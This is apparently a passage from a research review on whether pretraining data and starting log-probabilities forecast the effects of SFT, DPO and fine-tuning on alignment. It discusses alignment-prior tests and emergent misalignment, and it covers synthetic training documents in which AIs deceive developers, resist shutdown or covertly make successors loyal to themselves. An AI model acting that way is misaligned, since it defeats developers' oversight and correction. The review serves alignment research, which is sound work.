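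They changed the alignment prior, which is the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior a base model produces when prompted to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. Misaligned behavior includes deceiving developers, resisting shutdown and gathering power. Films, essays and research papers describe many AIs that do this. A model trained on this material may predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and then act on that prediction when prompted to be one.

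### Four versions of one model

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a shorter stage called midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. The four main versions differ in what their data contains about AI:

| Version | Text about AI in the training data |
|---|---|
| Default | Whatever the web text happened to contain |
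| Filtered | Very little, after a keyword filter |
| Misaligned examples | The default data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action |
| Aligned examples | The default data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI takes the aligned action |

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents cover the situations in these, with about 2,800 documents per question for each action. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether a leaning extends beyond the situations in the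 training data.

Each prompt tells the base model that it is an AI, lists the actions as (A) and (B), and ends with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a letter. Four wordings in two option orders make eight prompts, and the reported rate is the average across them. In a companion personality test, Tice and colleagues counted the letter with the highest log-probability as the model's choice, and the misalignment prompts could be scored the same way. The rate would then measure how often the misaligned letter had the higher log-probability, but not the size of the difference in nats.

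Because base models often can't use lettered options, midtraining included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the format. With most prompts, the models then picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. The default model had the strongest order bias, so its true leaning may be further from an even split than its score is.

The questions have clear answers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI chat model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

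### The base models' choices

| Version | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web text about AI therefore made the models more likely to choose misaligned actions, and adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. The aligned examples also reduced misaligned choices on the textbook questions, where the misaligned examples had no effect. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the 6-point rise from 45% to 51%, but they are unlikely to explain the fall to 9%.

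### After the same SFT and DPO

All four versions then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs. The next table gives results for the article questions. The helpful, honest and harmless prompt is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation.

| Version | Base model | Trained, told only that it is an AI assistant | Trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
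|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The middle column is the closest match to the base test, since in both the model was told only that it was an AI. In that comparison, training on more than 100,000 safety conversations lowered the default model's rate by just 4 percentage points. Most of the drop to 34% came from the system prompt.

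Tice and colleagues point out that the safety data was mainly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, and not about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The leaning may have lasted because nothing in the training opposed it, as with the opinion datasets that contained little disagreement about immigration. The DPO stage also used β = 5, which is very high. If the loss summed log-probabilities, as is standard, ideal training would move a gap by only 0.44 nats even when 90% of raters agreed.

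These results partly support the endpoint claim, that the starting preference predicts where a model ends up. The aligned-example model had the lowest rate before and after, and the filtered model stayed below the default. But the misaligned-example model went from the highest rate to the second lowest. Its rate fell by 24 points, while the same training changed the default's by 4, which also counts against the claim that a higher starting rate makes a model harder to change. These results don't test the limit claim, because nobody trained these models on data aimed at the behaviors in the test.

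One leaning can also fade while another in the same model lasts. The aligned-example base model scored lower than the default on Machiavellianism and psychopathy in the personality test, but SFT and DPO removed most of the differences between versions on these traits.

### Early and late examples

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end. One set of models was trained on them during midtraining, and another during a final 1 billion tokens of extra pretraining. Both used about 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, a tenth or less of what the original versions used.

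| Examples and when the model saw them | Base model | After SFT and DPO, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

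Examples added late changed the base models more than examples shown throughout, even though they amounted to less text. Misaligned examples added late also left the trained model worse than the default, so the surprising improvement occurred only when the model saw misaligned examples throughout. This may be due to timing or to the larger amount of text, since the experiment changed both.

Three further versions combined the filter with aligned examples, bringing the total to eleven. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between misalignment rates before and after training is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the six versions with aligned examples, it is about −0.14. The base test could therefore separate a model that chose misaligned actions 70% of the time from one that did so 5% of the time, but it couldn't predict which of two models at 1% and 9% would do better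 after training.

### Narrow harmful training

None of these starting points protected a model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four post-trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then had GPT-4o judge their answers to open questions. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, and no version did consistently better. After fine-tuning on the financial data, the aligned-example model recommended that a ruler of the world impose "absolute censorship".

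The endpoint claim fails here, because a 9% starting rate made no consistent difference to the result. The limit claim does no better, since a small amount of added training reversed a leaning that billions of tokens had helped to create. (Whether a base model's scores can predict the damage question by question is a matter for the next section.)

One possible reason is that all four models had learned what a harmful character is like, regardless of how they tended to portray AI assistants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies that trace character traits to directions in a model's internal activations. These directions appear early, persist through training and play a part in emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning could push a model along such a direction even if the model rarely used it before. An alignment prior measures how often a model plays a harmful character, which may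 not determine how hard it is to make the model switch characters.

### Toxic data can make toxicity easier to remove

Tice and colleagues suggest that the misaligned-example model improved so much because early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier for later training to target. The idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many abusive posts. A scoring tool rated the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

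| Treatment | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic under every treatment, though the difference after SFT was small. The treatments included steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes, without retraining it. DPO lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score by 22 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean model. After DPO, the score was lowest with 15% 4chan data and rose again with 20%.

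Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. It has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations 1 unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along some other concept, possibly one the model needs. At 0.2, the same change does much less damage. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a kind of sequence became less entangled as the training data included more of it. In the larger model, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately when pretraining had included 4chan.

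Strong steering still raised the loss on ordinary text, from 2.62 to 3.23 nats per token in the 4chan-trained model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. Weak steering raised it by only 0.03 in both, so it gives the fairer comparison, and there the 4chan-trained model had a large advantage.

The toxicity experiment clearly contradicts the simple form of the endpoint and cost claims, but its relevance to the misaligned-example model is less certain. Li and colleagues mixed in toxic text throughout pretraining, and Tice and colleagues did the same with misaligned examples in the one such version that improved. But Tice and colleagues did not check whether that version represented misalignment more cleanly.

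### The elasticity argument

A competing view is that a model will drift back toward what it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance, where a pretrained model is hard to change, and rebound, where a fine-tuned model reverts quickly when trained in the opposite direction.

They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$, so a token at 50% takes 1 bit and one at 12.5% takes 3. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

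Ji and colleagues then treat all the training data as one collection. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of further fine-tuning data. The distribution of the combined data is an average weighted by size:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}.$$

A model of limited size can't fit everything, so it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best. Saving 0.1 bits per token on 550 billion tokens saves 55 billion bits, while the same improvement on 4 billion tokens saves 0.4 billion. Under further assumptions about how the data is distributed, Ji and colleagues prove that as $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to each dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in fit, then up to a constant factor,

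$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. With the amounts of data in Tice and colleagues' experiment, a little extra training should damage the fit to the SFT data about 140 times as fast as it damages the fit to the pretraining data.

The theory's weak point is that it treats the datasets as one combined collection, while real training uses them one after another. Suppose 45% of the relevant pretraining text favors the misaligned action, but only 5% of the SFT data does. Weighted by size, the average is 44.7%, so the theory predicts that SFT will change almost nothing. Yet in the opinion experiments, SFT on 2,500 examples could reverse a model's leaning. A reasonable defense is that only a tiny part of the pretraining data resembles a conversation with an assistant,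 but then the size ratio that the theory needs is unknown.

### What the elasticity experiments found

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive stages of an SFT run. They trained an earlier stage on answers written by a later one, then did the reverse. Training back toward the earlier stage gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier stage's answers were more predictable, rather than that the model was returning to a preferred state.

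To test for rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts this account and extends it to individual training examples.

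But the second round of training used opposing examples, so the models may have followed the new data without being drawn to pretraining at all. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account of how that could happen. They divide the effect of SFT into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current probabilities. For answers of one token, a simplified version of the rebound force is

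$$-p \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p) \sum_j b_j^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $a_i$ are the probabilities of the different aligned answers given that the answer is aligned, and $b_j$ are the same for misaligned answers. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and there are ten equally likely misaligned answers. If the model always gives the same aligned answer, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten possibilities, the force is only −0.08. Narrow training data should therefore make alignment easier to undo.

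This formula has no term for pretraining. If there is one aligned and one misaligned answer, and a share $\alpha$ of the new data favors the aligned one, the two forces add up to $2(\alpha - p)$. This has the same form as the SFT push in the previous section, which is strongest when the model is furthest from its new data. This kind of rebound should also occur in both directions.

In the experiments, safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and models with emergent misalignment quickly recovered when trained on harmless ones. Models trained on narrower safety data also lost their safety faster, even when the second dataset was Alpaca's general instructions. All the models had trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so what looks like drift without opposing data could be a direct return to their earlier state.

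Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training can affect a model in ways its score doesn't show. They took models whose scores had returned to about the original level and repeated the first kind of training. Models that had received more of it the first time learned faster the second time. Two models with the same starting score can therefore need different amounts of training to reach the same result, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the score alone predicts how much training is needed. Elasticity doesn't explain the faster learning either, because it predicts that a model will return to its old state, not that it will leave that state faster.

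### Does elasticity fit the pretraining results?

Tice and colleagues tested this more directly by further fine-tuning their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, which had little to do with alignment. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. If pretraining exerted a steady pull, the rates should have drifted back toward their base models' rates.

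The default model is a weak test of whether further training restores an earlier rate, because its rate had moved only from 45% to 41% under the matching prompt, so there was little change to reverse. The misaligned-example model is a better test because its rate had fallen from 51% to 27%, and further training didn't restore it. That fall also fits poorly with elasticity, since about 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned examples should have pulled the model's rate above the default model's.

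The effect of timing is another problem for the theory. The base model that saw 0.5 billion tokens of aligned examples at the very end chose misaligned actions 0.9% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the model that saw at least ten times as many throughout. According to the compression argument, the order of the data shouldn't matter, only the amount. Emergent misalignment is also evidence that order matters, because a small dataset at the end outweighed everything before it.

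The general finding that base-model differences survived SFT and DPO fits elasticity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the safety data rarely addressed the tested behaviors. Ji and colleagues provide good evidence that a small amount of opposing data can undo safety training. The evidence that models return to their pretrained behavior without such data is much weaker.

### Knowledge that was never in the data

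Restoring missing knowledge is much harder than reversing a leaning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of the same size on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, most of them harmless, and did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the missing topics when the test compared the log-probabilities of full answers.

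O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this better than the alternatives in nearly every test. Earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same text. Something like rebound therefore does occur without opposing data when training has only suppressed the knowledge.

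This is the section's best support for the cost claim, but it doesn't establish a limit on what training can change. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the original pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect getting good data to be harder, because the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to build. The filtered models could also answer many of the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering removed knowledge but not the ability to use new information.

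Filtering has not protected models against bad behavior in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained with less harmful text, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, differ from knowledge. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be toxic without knowing any particular fact.

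Changing a model's propensity can take a much smaller shift in log-probability than teaching it a missing fact. If a model picks the misaligned option 9% of the time on some question, it can already write both answers, and a shift of only 2.3 nats in the log-odds brings it to an even split. A technical answer of ten unfamiliar tokens, each with a probability of 1%, starts at a log-probability of −46 nats. Narrow harmful training can also change a propensity across many situations at once, while learning one missing fact does little to help the model learn the next.

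## Which measurements taken before training forecast its result

Narrow harmful training damaged all of Tice and colleagues' models, including the one with the lowest starting rate of misaligned choices. Other studies also suggest that a starting score only weakly predicts how much fine-tuning will change a behavior, and that forecasts improve when they also use the training data. Log-probabilities have predicted some results well, but testers measured them on the training text or on worked solutions to the same kind of task. None of the forecasting studies below tested the log-odds gap between two candidate answers.

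### How a starting score can mislead

A behavior that a model shows 60% of the time can rise by at most 40 percentage points, while one at 10% can rise by 90. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, correct for this in EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior before and after fine-tuning. They divide the change by the room available for a rise, or headroom:

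$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise from 10% to 28% is 18 of the 90 available points, and a rise from 60% to 68% is 8 of 40, so both score 0.20.

The correction matters most for deception, which started at rates between 46% and 70%. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 on deception, averaged over 13 fine-tuning datasets. From those starting rates, that score means a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points.

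Changes with the same headroom score can differ in log-odds. Going from 10% to 28% gives the same score as going from 60% to 68%, but the first takes 1.25 nats and the second only 0.35. An increase of 1 nat moves a behavior from 10% to 23%, for a headroom score of 0.15, or from 60% to 80%, for a score of 0.51. The correction can therefore make a behavior that starts high look easier to change. Log-odds have no ceiling, so a tester who has the log-probabilities can compare changes in the gap directly.

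Falls in score need a different denominator from rises. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) divides a rise by the headroom and a fall by the starting score, so drops from 60% to 30% and from 10% to 5% both come out as −0.5. The EMERGE formula would give −0.75 and −0.06.

A second problem is that any random error in the starting score also enters the change, with the opposite sign, because the change is the final score minus the starting score. Suppose a tester measures the same model twice, with no training in between, and random error accounts for half the variation between questions. The calculated change will have a correlation of about −0.5 with the first measurement, because questions that scored high by luck tend to score lower the second time. The tester can fix this by measuring the starting model twice, with separate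 samples or paraphrases, and using one measurement to make the forecast and the other to calculate the change.

A negative relationship can also be real. SFT on balanced data, for example, changes the strongest leanings the most.

Forecasting the final score instead of the change creates the opposite problem. For example, DPO barely changed Zephyr's ranking accuracy, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right without using any information about the training. A starting score is useful as a forecast only if it predicts the final score better than assuming no change does.

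### Which questions go wrong after harmful fine-tuning

A model's starting scores might predict which questions it will answer badly after fine-tuning, even if they can't predict how badly it will behave overall. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models. They fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, and compared each question's score with the pretrained model's score on the same question. The scores are based on free-form answers, not log-probabilities: the researchers sampled 50 or 100 answers per question and had AI judges rate how harmless they were.

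| Question set | Questions | Fine-tuned models | Average correlation with the pretrained model | Models with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 6 |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. The correlation is probably real on the larger sets, but it is too weak to identify which questions will go wrong. The pretrained model was also two training stages before the final model, because its developers had turned it into a chat model before the harmful fine-tuning began.

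The models' internal activations predicted more. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations that each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning, measured them along 150 directions and fitted a regression to the later harmlessness scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. Activations from the pretrained model and from the chat model both predicted the scores.

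The regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer can use it only after finishing the training run. A regression fitted after one fine-tuning run could serve as a forecast if it predicted the results of another. It probably wouldn't transfer perfectly, since Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern of damage across questions also depends on the training data.

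### Surprising text spreads further

The best evidence that a log-probability can forecast an effect of training comes from a study of teaching models new facts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,320 short texts, each leading up to one of 12 keywords. One text, about hurricanes, ends by linking the feeling of joy with the color vermilion. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data, and repeated the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches.

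They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". After learning the vermilion text, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Their "priming" score measures this spread as the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}.$$

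The probability a model gave a keyword in the text containing it, measured before training, was the most consistent predictor of whether the keyword would spread to other prompts after training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread, while more probable ones hardly did. The other seven measurements included the text's length, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The pattern held in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and appeared after the model had seen a text only three times.

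A ratio like this could create the baseline problem described above, because a rare word's probability can grow by a larger factor. But each keyword appears in 110 of the texts, and its probability after the test prompts before training is the same for all 110. The relationship also appeared within these groups, where the denominator can't account for differences between texts.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the low probability causes the spread. They added intermediate explanations to the 48 texts that spread most, to make the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Other kinds of rewriting reduced the spread less. This is good evidence of a causal effect, although the added explanations also changed the texts in other ways.

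The mechanism is unknown. One possible explanation is that a surprising keyword needs a larger change in the model, since raising its probability from 0.001% to near certainty takes about 11.5 nats, compared with 2.3 nats from 10%. Texts that the model memorized more strongly in the first few steps spread more in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

This result complicates the opening section's claim that an unlikely statement may take more training to learn, because learning it also changes the rest of the model more. A tester who wants to predict side effects should therefore score the training examples as well as the candidate answers in the test. These texts taught odd facts, so the one-in-a-thousand threshold may not apply to opinions or safety-related behavior.

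### What a forecaster gains from the starting rate

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of forecasting before training, a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A typical question is whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on sycophantic business advice will make it more deceptive.

The researchers fine-tuned the models, then sampled 20 answers to each of 200 multiple-choice questions per failure. Each question had one misaligned option. A failure counted as emerging if the misaligned option became significantly more common and the rise was larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers. The second condition matters because with 200 paired questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

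Their forecaster is a logistic regression on four signals, two of which an AI agent produces by reading the dataset. The researchers fitted it on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets, for a total of 426 cases. They measured accuracy by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't.

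| Signal | Weight in the forecast | AUROC when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| How often this failure emerged in other training runs | +0.96 | 0.713 |
| How coherently the data pushes toward this failure | −0.50 | 0.717 |
| How strongly the data pushes toward any of the failures | +2.40 | 0.688 |
| How often the model already chose the misaligned option | −0.19 | 0.410 |

All four measurements together reached 0.801. The weight on coherence is negative only because the two data signals are nearly identical and the regression uses one to correct the other.

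The starting rate contributed very little to the forecast. A starting rate one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of emergence by about 0.83. In a like-for-like comparison, removing the starting rate lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.782, while removing both data signals lowered it to 0.736.

Across different failures in the training runs, higher starting rates went with more emergence, because some failures are common both before and after fine-tuning. But within a single failure, the cases that emerged tended to have slightly lower starting rates. *Alignment Forecasting* calls this negative relationship "largely mechanical", since the benchmark defines emergence as a gain over the starting rate. Starting rates were near 3% and had plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the relationship.

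Sampled rates near zero are of little use for forecasting. With 20 samples per question, an option with a probability of 1% and one with a probability of 0.001% will usually both score zero, although their log-odds differ by 6.9 nats. A log-odds gap might have predicted more, but the benchmark didn't measure one.

The forecaster mostly ranks datasets and failures by risk, because three of its four signals don't depend on the model. But the starting model also affected the outcome of training, accounting for 19% of the variation in emergence, compared with 33% for the dataset and 8% for the type of failure. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset and from random noise. The starting rate doesn't capture most of the model's effect.

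The combined forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a forecast that gave every case the test set's average chance of emergence, 22%. It improved on that baseline but still made large errors.

Fine-tuning cheaper, weaker models on the same data first is a practical alternative. When leading chat models forecast the results directly, their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Three of them were also given the changes measured in weaker models after such fine-tuning, and their AUROCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. All of this evidence comes from SFT on datasets of 1,000 examples, so it doesn't show how well the same signals would forecast the results of DPO or RL.

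### Reading the data through the starting model

Training text that looks harmless to a reader can still change a model's behavior, so some researchers use the starting model's activations to interpret the data. Liu and colleagues tested whether this method predicts the side effects of training. They trained copies of four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, each to follow one value, such as a form of honesty, and measured how training changed each copy's support for 66 values. They trained on 49 values in total, using SFT and DPO separately for each.

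Before any of this training, the researchers represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. Training on one value should also raise similar values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects of training. The best methods, which recorded the model's activations on answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, reached 0.45.

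Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but training a model to be honest may affect its kindness more than training it to be kind affects its honesty. The highest correlation a similarity-based method could reach was therefore about 0.89, so a correlation of 0.45 is about half of what was achievable. The comparison didn't include the model's starting score on each value.

The same measure also helped predict how firmly a model would hold its new values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that went against those values. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the values in the set were similar by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was only 0.12, and not significant, when similarity was measured between the values' written descriptions.

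Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applies a related method to whole preference datasets. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models, runs each pair of answers through the starting model and breaks the activations into separate concepts. It predicts that DPO will strengthen the concepts that appear more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

The mathematics is the DPO formula from earlier, with the reward split into parts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind the method, write the ideal result as

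$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + K(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c_i$ measures how strongly the answer expresses concept $i$, and $K(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This assumes that the concepts are independent. As in the earlier formula, the starting gap affects where the gap ends up, but the concepts and β alone determine how far it moves. If real training came close to this ideal, testers would need the data to forecast the change and the starting preference to forecast the endpoint.

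Goodfire, which sells the method as part of a product, reports that its predictions explain 90% of the variation in which behaviors DPO strengthens or weakens. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.45 above, because predicting the effect of a concept that appears in the preferred answers is probably easier than predicting how training on one value will affect others.

Its case studies show why a prediction for each concept can be more useful than an average score. Most use Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs from the developers of the Olmo models. DPO on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and the method traced this to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a fictional framing. A general test for sycophancy found almost no change, but the average hid that the trained model had become sycophantic about pseudo-profound physics questions.

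To check the method, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers, until about half of the trained model's responses mentioned goblins. The method found the planted concept and could remove its effect, but the fixes only partly reversed the increase in invented web links.

These methods can still miss changes that come from how DPO works. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, both answers were refusals, and the difference between them contained almost nothing about complying. A forecast based only on the concepts that differ between the answers would probably have missed the fall in refusal rates.

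The starting model may also matter when a trait is extremely rare. Bhalla and colleagues think preference training almost certainly can't teach a trait that is too improbable after SFT without damaging other abilities. So when they planted traits to test their method, they put them in 5% of the SFT data as well as the DPO data. DPO can raise the probability of any answer in its pairs, so their claim is only about the damage to other abilities.

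### Perplexity and early test scores

Developers often choose between models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token on ordinary text. Lower values mean better predictions, and larger models usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues tested whether perplexity also predicts fine-tuning results among models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different pretraining objectives and data, fine-tuned them all, and checked how often each measurement correctly predicted which of two models would do better after fine-tuning.

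| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common-sense reasoning | Answering from retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on spans removed from a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Answering from documents after a few examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned combination of five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

On all three tasks, the model with the higher ordinary perplexity did better after fine-tuning 62% to 67% of the time, although developers expect lower perplexity to predict better results. A likely reason is that some versions had been trained to fill in missing spans of text, which may make them worse at predicting the next token but better after fine-tuning. The reversal may therefore be specific to this group of models.

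The best single measurement was how well the models did on a task similar to those they would later be trained on. Even a learned combination of measurements was wrong in about a quarter of comparisons between two models, mostly when their results after training were similar.

Scores on the target task can also be poor predictors. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RL on mathematics problems. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

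Some ways of raising the SFT score reduced how much the model then improved with RL. Training on the same SFT examples for eight rounds instead of two gave a higher score after SFT but a lower one after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but those models improved less during RL. With Qwen3, extra rounds of SFT raised the score before RL and lowered the final one.

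Two other measurements taken after SFT predicted the result of RL better than the SFT score did. One was the loss on held-out worked solutions, where a higher loss predicted a worse result. The other was pass@k with a large $k$, which estimates coverage. Depending on the setup, they explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation than the SFT score did. The finding for pass@k is consistent with experiments by Clay and colleagues and by Qu, in which the success of RL depended on whether the starting model ever produced a correct answer.

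Loss on unseen solutions forecast RL results well, while perplexity predicted them in the wrong direction, even though both are averages of log-probabilities. Kang and colleagues measured loss on text very close to what the models would have to write, and compared models with the same pretraining. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on general text and compared models with different pretraining. A starting preference should likewise forecast best when the tester scores answers like those in the training and compares versions of the same base model.

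### A test of the log-odds gap as a forecast

Testing the log-odds gap itself would take an experiment that varies the starting gap, the amount of training and the training method separately. Olmo 3 would be a suitable base model, since its developers released its training data and the model from each stage. The experiment could go like this:

1. **Measure the gap twice.** Write 300 questions with two candidate answers each, and score every question with two separate sets of paraphrases. Set aside 100 questions on topics that don't appear in the training data.
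2. **Vary the starting gap.** Use light SFT to make four copies of the model in which the target answer trails its rival by about 1, 3, 5 and 10 nats. Keep the original model as a fifth version, so that the test includes leanings from pretraining.
3. **Record the forecasts.** Before the main training, publish a predicted final gap for every question set aside. Compare forecasts based on no change, the starting gap alone, the training data alone, and the gap and data together. Set their weights in a pilot run with different data.
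4. **Vary the amount of training.** Train each version with SFT, DPO and RL at a constant learning rate, and save the model after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples.
5. **Train controls.** Give a second copy of each version the same amount of training on neutral data of similar length and format. For RL, use rewards that have nothing to do with the target answers.
6. **Score the questions set aside.** Subtract the control's change from the trained model's change, and check whether free answers moved in the same direction.

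Training five versions with three methods on two kinds of data, and repeating each combination three times, takes 90 runs. Before RL, the tester should also record how often each version produces the target answer.

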